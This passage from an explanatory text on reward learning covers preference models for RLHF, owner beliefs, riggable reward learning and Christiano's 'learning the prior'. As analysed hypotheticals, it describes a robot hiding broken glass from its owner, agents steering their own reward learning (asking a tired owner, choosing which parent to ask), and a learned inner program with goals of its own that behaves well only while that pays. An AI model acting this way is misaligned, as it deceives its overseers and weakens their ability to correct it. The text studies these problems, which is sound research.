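where V is the most reward the van could still earn from a given position. Suppose each move costs 1 and the goal is five moves away. A clip of two moves towards the goal has a regret of 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, counting costs as positive numbers. A clip of two moves away from it has a regret of 2 + 7 − 5 = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model expects people to be indifferent, whereas the regret model expects 98% to prefer the first. For the tidying robot, a clip that stops while a glass is sliding off the table contains no breakage yet, but the owner can see what is coming.

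The regret model predicted people's answers better, with a log-loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the three gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so even the better model left a lot unexplained. The regret model more often led to a nearly optimal policy with 18 to 90 answers, but both models always did with about 180 or more. However, Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the clips to help the usual model. Without those clips, the usual model did worse than a random policy.

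Some errors remain no matter how many answers people give. Under the usual model, adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change how people compare clips of equal length, but it can reverse the goal. If each move costs 1, the van should hurry to its destination, and if each move earns 1, it may earn the most by never arriving. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers would reveal the best policies if people instead answered as the regret model assumes.

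In a 2026 follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's answers to fit the model instead. They showed people the total reward or regret of each clip, trained them to work it out, or reworded the question. To encourage answers based on regret, for example, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the intended model and whether the learned reward functions improved.

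| Change | Aiming for total reward | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the figure for each clip | Answers moved, rewards improved | Answers moved, rewards improved |
| Train people in the same game | Answers moved, rewards got worse | Answers moved, rewards improved |
| Train people in a different game | Answers moved, rewards improved | No clear change in answers, rewards improved |
| Reword the question | Answers moved slightly, rewards improved | No clear change in answers, rewards improved |

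The first row compares groups of about 40 people, but the others compare groups of only 9 or 10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also judged the improvement in rewards from graphs, without a statistical test. They suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. They attribute the one case in which rewards got worse to the total-reward model, which can't always identify the right reward function. Teaching people to answer as a model assumes is therefore of limited use if the model has this flaw.

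In both studies, the researchers gave people goals to work towards, which makes it possible to check the likelihood. But people may report their own wishes differently, and no experiment of this kind can check that directly.

### What the owner thinks happened

People also judge the robot by what they believe it did, which may differ from what it did. Suppose the robot breaks a glass, hides the pieces under the sofa and leaves the table especially neat. The owner prefers this result to the one from a day when the robot worked carefully. If the robot assumes the owner saw everything, it will conclude that neatness matters more than breakage. If it models the owner's beliefs, it will conclude nothing about breakage, because the owner thought nothing had broken on either day.

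If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the owner's answer depends on

Σ wᵢ × (believed amount of feature i in A − believed amount in B)

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. Suppose a crash from the kitchen makes the owner 50% sure that a glass broke. The answer then reflects only half the weight on breakage, and a robot that treats the owner as certain will underestimate the weight by half. A model of the owner's beliefs can correct this. But if the owner never notices a feature, no number of answers will reveal its weight, and if two features always appear together in the owner's beliefs, the answers reveal only their combined weight. The belief model is also a further assumption that somebody has to justify.

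### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that learns its reward function while acting may influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. A successful banker gets a reward of 10 and a successful doctor gets 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

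Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with. A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal, the child still asks her, because the remaining 9 points (10 − 1) are more than the 1 point available to a doctor.

A process is unriggable if no action changes the expected reward function, but this condition is too weak. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it wants the other side to win. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

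The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning the reward function depends only on facts the agent can't change. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either of them only reveals what the answer already was. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

They tested the difference in a small grid where the agent could visit either parent, collect money as a banker or pick up a stethoscope as a doctor. Each move cost 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

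| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother although it knows the answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
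| Both give the same answer, but it is unknown which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent can predict that it would learn to be a doctor if it asked. It avoids asking because the rules credit it with half the banker's reward until somebody answers.

A correct Bayesian update prevents this kind of steering. Suppose the tidying robot is 90% sure that its owner values care. It should expect a careful answer with probability 0.74, which would raise its confidence to 97%, and a fast answer with probability 0.26, which would lower it to 69%. The weighted average is still 90%, so the robot can't expect asking to shift its belief in either direction. But suppose the robot knows that its owner always picks the fast clip when tired, while its update rule ignores tiredness. It can then steer its belief toward speed by asking at midnight, when the owner is tired.

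Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raises this point in reply to Armstrong's heroin example. Shah agrees that a system has an incentive to steer its learning if one part updates beliefs by a fixed rule and a better-informed part chooses the actions. He proposes an assistance game, in which a person and an AI both try to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The AI plans its actions and its learning together, and the reward function stays fixed, so the best policy can't include rigging the evidence. Armstrong answers that the AI would not count giving people heroin as rigging, because it assumes that a request for heroin shows a genuine preference. Shah grants that an AI with wrong assumptions about people could still learn the wrong preferences. An assistance game removes the incentive to rig the learning, but its designers still have to choose a likelihood.

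Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody would have written down and put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own note, but doing so wouldn't reveal what the original would have contained. But people have to define the process carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while the agent is running will be riggable.

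### Learning the human prior

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with human comparisons, thinks that a neural network's prior can be a safety problem. Suppose the tidying robot has learned from its owner's feedback on a thousand rooms that the owner inspected. The feedback fits both "break nothing" and "break nothing that the owner will notice". In rooms that the owner never checks, the robot's prior determines which rule it follows. That prior comes from the network's design and training method, and people might not endorse the resulting rule.

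Christiano also worries that a network with a poor prior could gain accuracy by learning an internal program that reasons from a better prior. Such a program might pursue goals of its own and behave well only as long as doing so produces good predictions. He is unsure how serious this problem is in practice, but considers it a major obstacle in theory.

His proposal is to learn the prior that people would use. Let Z be a few pages of background assumptions, such as facts about the world and advice on how to extrapolate trends. People judge how plausible Z is, and predict individual cases on the assumption that it is true. A network learns to imitate these predictions, and the program searches for the Z with the highest value of

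log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over known cases x with outcomes y. People then use the chosen Z to make predictions about new kinds of cases, and the network learns to imitate those too. Nobody has to read the whole dataset, and human judgement decides how the lessons carry over.

Suppose people give one text a probability of 0.1 and another 0.001. They typically give the true outcome a probability of 0.6 when using the first text and 0.7 when using the second. After 20 cases, the first text has the higher score, at −12.5 compared with −14.0. After 100 cases, the second leads, at −42.6 compared with −53.4.

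*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which draws on work with Christiano at OpenAI, calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through texts may be much harder than training a network directly. If the text is only a few pages long, the system is also limited to what a person could predict after reading it. Christiano suggests using much longer texts, which people would evaluate with help from AI systems that debate the question or break it into parts. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says the central issue is how to represent these background assumptions, and it does not regard the idea as a complete plan for alignment.

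Another objection is that the network that imitates people still has an ordinary neural network's prior. Christiano answers that the prior matters less if the network's training cases are a random sample of the cases it will face. Critics reply that training can still miss rare failures. Suppose a network trained on N cases gives a disastrous answer once in every 10N cases on average. Such an answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing in training, but there is a 63% chance that at least one appears in the next 10N cases. Christiano agrees that random sampling protects only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

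If the method worked, it could supply many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people share, including judgements about which actions are mistakes. But it would also reproduce people's disagreements about them. Somebody would have to decide whose judgements to learn, and how to ask for them, before a robot could use the human prior to interpret its owner's behaviour.
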